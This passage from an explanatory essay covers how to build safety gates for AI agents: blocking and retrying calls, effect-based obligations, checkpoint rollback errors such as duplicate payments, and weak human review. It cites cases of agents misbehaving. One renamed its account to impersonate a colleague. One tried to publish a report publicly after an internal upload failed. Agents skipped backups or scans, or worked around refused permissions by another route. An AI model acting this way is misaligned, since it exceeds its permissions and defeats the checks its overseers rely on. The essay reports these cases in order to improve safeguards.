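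Stopping can also leave a mistake in place. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited for 81 turns. The run ended with no code and the account still under the wrong name.

Engineers can make stopping safer by changing the order of the agent's steps. The shop's agent could leave the payment details untouched until someone has confirmed the deletion. The gate could then stop the agent before the DELETE without affecting that night's billing.

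### Blocking the call and asking again

Baheri and Wei handled forbidden calls in three ways. Some of their simulated agents could choose only from permitted actions, while another halted as soon as it proposed a forbidden one. For the language models, the gate blocked the call and prompted the model for another, halting the run only at the fourth blocked call in a row. Their theorem covers all three methods because a blocked call changes nothing in the environment and the agent still executes only permitted calls. The certified risk is therefore the same, but the amount of useful work the agent completes can differ greatly.

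In the file-system test, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model tended to change permissions before obtaining confirmation. When the gate blocked that call and prompted the model again, the model obtained the confirmation, and its success rate rose from 3.3 to 38.7 percent. Immediate halting would have ended each of these runs at the first forbidden call. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did not benefit. With its randomness set to zero, it always opened with the forbidden permission change, never completed the task and always ended in a halt.

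Asking the agent to try again also makes false alarms less disruptive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces most of the permission prompts in the company's coding agent. It wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. If each false block ended the task and the errors were independent, about 18 percent of harmless 50-call tasks would end early. Instead, when the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands control to the user, or ends the process if no user is present.

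OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 720 reviewed actions, of which the reviewer denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

However, the agent may try to get around the refusal. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several permission requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still stayed within the intended limit. Retries also give an imperfect gate more chances to make a mistake. An overly strict gate can leave the agent with no permitted next step, as SiLR's strictest rule did.

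A retry may also differ from what the user approved. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) therefore uses up the user's confirmation when the agent attempts the write. If the write fails, the agent needs a new confirmation to try again.

Designers must also decide what happens when the gate itself fails. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, an error inside a check lets the original call through, which avoids extra false blocks. Bastani's filter instead uses the backup policy when its check does not finish in time. For a DELETE on live data, Bastani's choice is safer as long as waiting does no harm.

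### Detours that drop a protection

An agent that cannot do a task the intended way may try a worse way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case where an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but a classifier stopped it.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Detour Is the Danger*, studied how often agents drop a required protection when they work around a failed tool. Their tasks required the agent to back up a file before changing it, scan a file before uploading it, or validate access before querying a database. They ran seven models, most from 2024 and 2025, on 12 tasks and made some of the tools fail.

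When the protective tool failed, agents acted without protection in 41 of 249 runs. When failures were placed at random, this happened in 9 of 247 runs, partly because fewer of those failures affected the protective tool. The agent still completed the task in 39 of these 50 unprotected runs, so a test that measured only completion would have counted those 39 as successes.

Even when every tool worked, agents lost or skipped a protection in 84 of 251 runs. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a failure, but in 25 of 36 runs it had ignored them from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept them in all 36 of its runs.

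In a second experiment, the agents could check a signed record of whether the protection had worked. In 68 runs, they received a valid answer that it had not, and still planned the unprotected action.

Ma and colleagues' remedy, ARGUS, attaches each requirement to an effect instead of to a particular tool. For the DELETE, a requirement might be that an independent copy of the affected rows exists. The agent may make that copy with any suitable tool, but it cannot delete the rows without one. ARGUS has three parts:

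1. The *obligation manager* keeps the list of requirements and the evidence that each one has been met. The evidence applies only to a specific version of the data, so changing a file makes an earlier scan invalid.
2. The *plan validator* tries the agent's alternative plan in an isolated copy. It rejects a plan that copies the rows after deleting them, even though the plan contains the right steps.
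3. The *effect controller* checks the requirements again immediately before each real action, including actions outside a validated plan.

Let $O(P, a_t, s_t)$ be the requirements that the operator's policy $P$ sets for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and let $E_t$ be the evidence so far. The requirements still outstanding are

$$U_t = \{\, o \in O(P, a_t, s_t) : o \text{ is not satisfied by } E_t \text{ in state } s_t \,\},$$

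and the controller allows the action only when $U_t$ is empty. A failed backup tool can leave a requirement outstanding, but it cannot remove the requirement from the list.

Ma and colleagues then ran 864 trials with four models, comparing no enforcement, blocking alone, and blocking with guidance on how to meet the outstanding requirements. All 97 losses of protection occurred without enforcement. They note that this result is expected when every action passes through a gate, so it does not show that every action would do so in a real deployment.

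When the protective tool failed, some models completed more tasks with guidance than with blocking alone. GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance, and DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Qwen Plus improved only a little, and DeepSeek V4 Pro already completed nearly every task with blocking alone.

Simulating whole recovery plans probably contributed little to this gain, since the validator accepted only 23 plans in the experiment and agents executed 21 of them. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from telling the agent which requirements were missing and enforcing them, which depends more on a good list of requirements than on a good forecast.

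### Substituting a safer action

A gate can also choose the alternative itself, as ReGuard does by executing the action with the highest learned safety value. Ray points out that, in the theory of program monitoring, a monitor that can hold back actions and release them later can enforce more rules than one that can only stop the program. Irreversible effects limit this advantage, because the monitor cannot recall an email once it has been sent.

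ARGUS replaces some database queries with safer ones that run on a restricted view instead of the original tables. The view contains only the rows and columns the agent may see. The replacement is safe because it can only reveal less than the original query, but the agent may get an incomplete answer.

A safe fallback is harder to find for calls that change data. The shop's gate could mark the old accounts inactive instead of deleting them, which keeps every row. But if inactive accounts cannot place orders, a loyal customer who phones tomorrow would be turned away. Someone would have to choose a substitute in advance for each kind of call, and the gate would have to check it as carefully as the DELETE.

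### Undoing what the agent has done

The shop can add the customers back to the newsletter service, but it cannot restore card details that the payment provider has erased. It can only ask the customers to enter their card details again and suspend their billing until they do. An undo procedure therefore has to deal with each completed step separately.

Many agent frameworks offer a simpler kind of undo. They save checkpoints of the agent's conversation and progress, and sometimes its files, and restore one after an error. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains why this can repeat a payment. Suppose the agent pays a supplier $500 and crashes before saving a new checkpoint. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the payment, so the agent has no record of having paid and pays again.

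Ordinary software avoids this problem by attaching the same reference number to every retry, so the bank recognises the duplicate. A restored language model writes the request again and may generate a new number, in which case the bank treats it as a second payment. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with a simulated bank, all 10 restores led to a duplicate, while 10 runs without a restore led to none. They also found reports of repeated or leftover effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed.

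Taking the checkpoint at a different moment would not solve this. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) interrupted 96 workflows between an external action (a payment, a message or a change to an online resource) and the record of it. Recovery went wrong in 90 cases when the agent acted before recording, because it could repeat an action it had already taken, and in 93 cases when it recorded first, because it could skip an action it had never taken.

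Restoring only part of the state causes other errors. For instance, a file may return to an earlier, unchecked version while the agent's notes still record it as checked. Wu and colleagues restored checkpoints in 1,735 runs across five frameworks. In 67.2 percent of the runs, the checkpoint failed to restore some internal state that mattered to the task. Only 2.3 percent involved a forgotten external effect, but few of the tasks acted on outside services.

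Zheng and colleagues propose an *effect log*, a record of irreversible calls. The system keeps the log outside the agent and does not roll it back. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. If the call means the same as an earlier one, the system returns the recorded result instead of running the call again. If the recipient or the amount has changed, the system blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of work. The log also shows which one-time approvals the agent has already used.

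They have not yet built this system, and the comparing model could misjudge whether two calls mean the same thing. The log also needs to handle a crash that happens after a payment is made but before it is recorded. One solution is for the gate to choose the reference number, record it before paying, and use the same number on every retry. The log would then prevent a second payment but would not reverse the first.

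Returning to a checkpoint may not correct the original mistake either. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed agent runs, most of them on question-answering tasks. Restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. The fault typically entered about 18 percent of the way through the run and became visible much later, so a recent checkpoint would often contain it.

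### Handing over to a person

A person who takes over after HALT or repeated blocks has to notice what is wrong. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern routine commands, so the rate alone is not evidence that users are careless.

A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

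Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers were also working in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people working on their own projects. But the gap is very large, and the testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring both the testers and the classifier to approve every command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

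The classifier does not fully replace human review. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, the classifier missed 17 percent. Anthropic says that in these misses it usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The company still recommends that people review important changes to production systems.

Studies of other reviewers have found similar results. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Better code could explain some of this, but the study did not measure code quality directly.

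*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt did not give enough information for a sensible decision, often because it showed a command without its effects on the files.

People may pay more attention to larger decisions. Anthropic's users reject 39 percent of the plans its agent presents for approval, although they may do so simply because they want something different. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that agents should confirm the goal and scope before they start. It also proposes that previews of an action's effects would lead to better decisions, but researchers have yet to test this.

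In the shop example, both ideas would mean asking the employee once, before the first of the three steps, and showing them a list of the customers who had ordered by telephone. Users asked 1.6 times per harmless run, as they would have been with Waghmare and Sufi's gate, would probably soon start giving the kind of approval that Anthropic measured.

The person also needs time to respond. In Yu and colleagues' study, reviewers took a median of 3.9 hours to respond in the earlier half and 13.5 hours in the later half. Reviews of proposed code are seldom urgent, and an alarm would get a faster answer, but a cleanup that stops at six in the evening may have to wait until morning. An approval can also expire while the work is paused. In 112 scripted tests where the permission had changed or could no longer be confirmed, the basic version of ARGUS rejected none of the actions, while a version that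 rechecked the permission just before acting rejected all of them.

### What a recoverable set would have to specify

For the shop, the recoverable set (the states from which the backup policy can still reach safety) has to allow for events that the agent does not control, such as new orders and scheduled jobs. Let $W$ be the collection of such events that the designers plan for, and let $\varphi_t(x, w)$ be the state after $t$ hours of recovery from $x$ while the events $w$ take place. One possible definition is

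$$R = \{\, x : \varphi_t(x,w) \notin F \ \text{for } 0 \le t \le T \ \text{and } \varphi_T(x,w) \in S_H, \ \text{for every } w \in W \,\}.$$

Here $T$ is the recovery time, and $S_H$ is the set of states that stay acceptable for $H$ hours if nobody intervenes. If the recovery ends by calling a person, $H$ has to be longer than that person may take to respond. $T$ and $H$ are measured in hours instead of agent steps because the billing job runs on a schedule.

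The state $x$ would have to include not only the rows of the database but also the steps the agent has already completed, the emails and payments already sent, the jobs due to run, the approvals still in force, and the age and location of every backup. The failure set $F$ would have to include harm during the recovery, such as a customer receiving a false payment demand while the shop restores the table.

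The backup policy would have to be a tested procedure that uses credentials the agent cannot change. For the cleanup, it might suspend billing for the affected accounts, restore any deleted rows from the saved copy, return the customers to the newsletter list and alert an employee. The designers would also have to decide which losses they accept, since a recovery that leaves the shop having to apologize may be tolerable, but one that loses a month's orders is not.

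With this definition, the gate should have acted one step earlier and rejected the cancellation of the payment details, even though the DELETE looks like the more dangerous command. After the agent removed the customers from the newsletter service, the backup policy could still return the shop to an acceptable state. After the agent cancelled the payment details, the policy could do so only if the shop was willing to ask every affected customer for a card number again.
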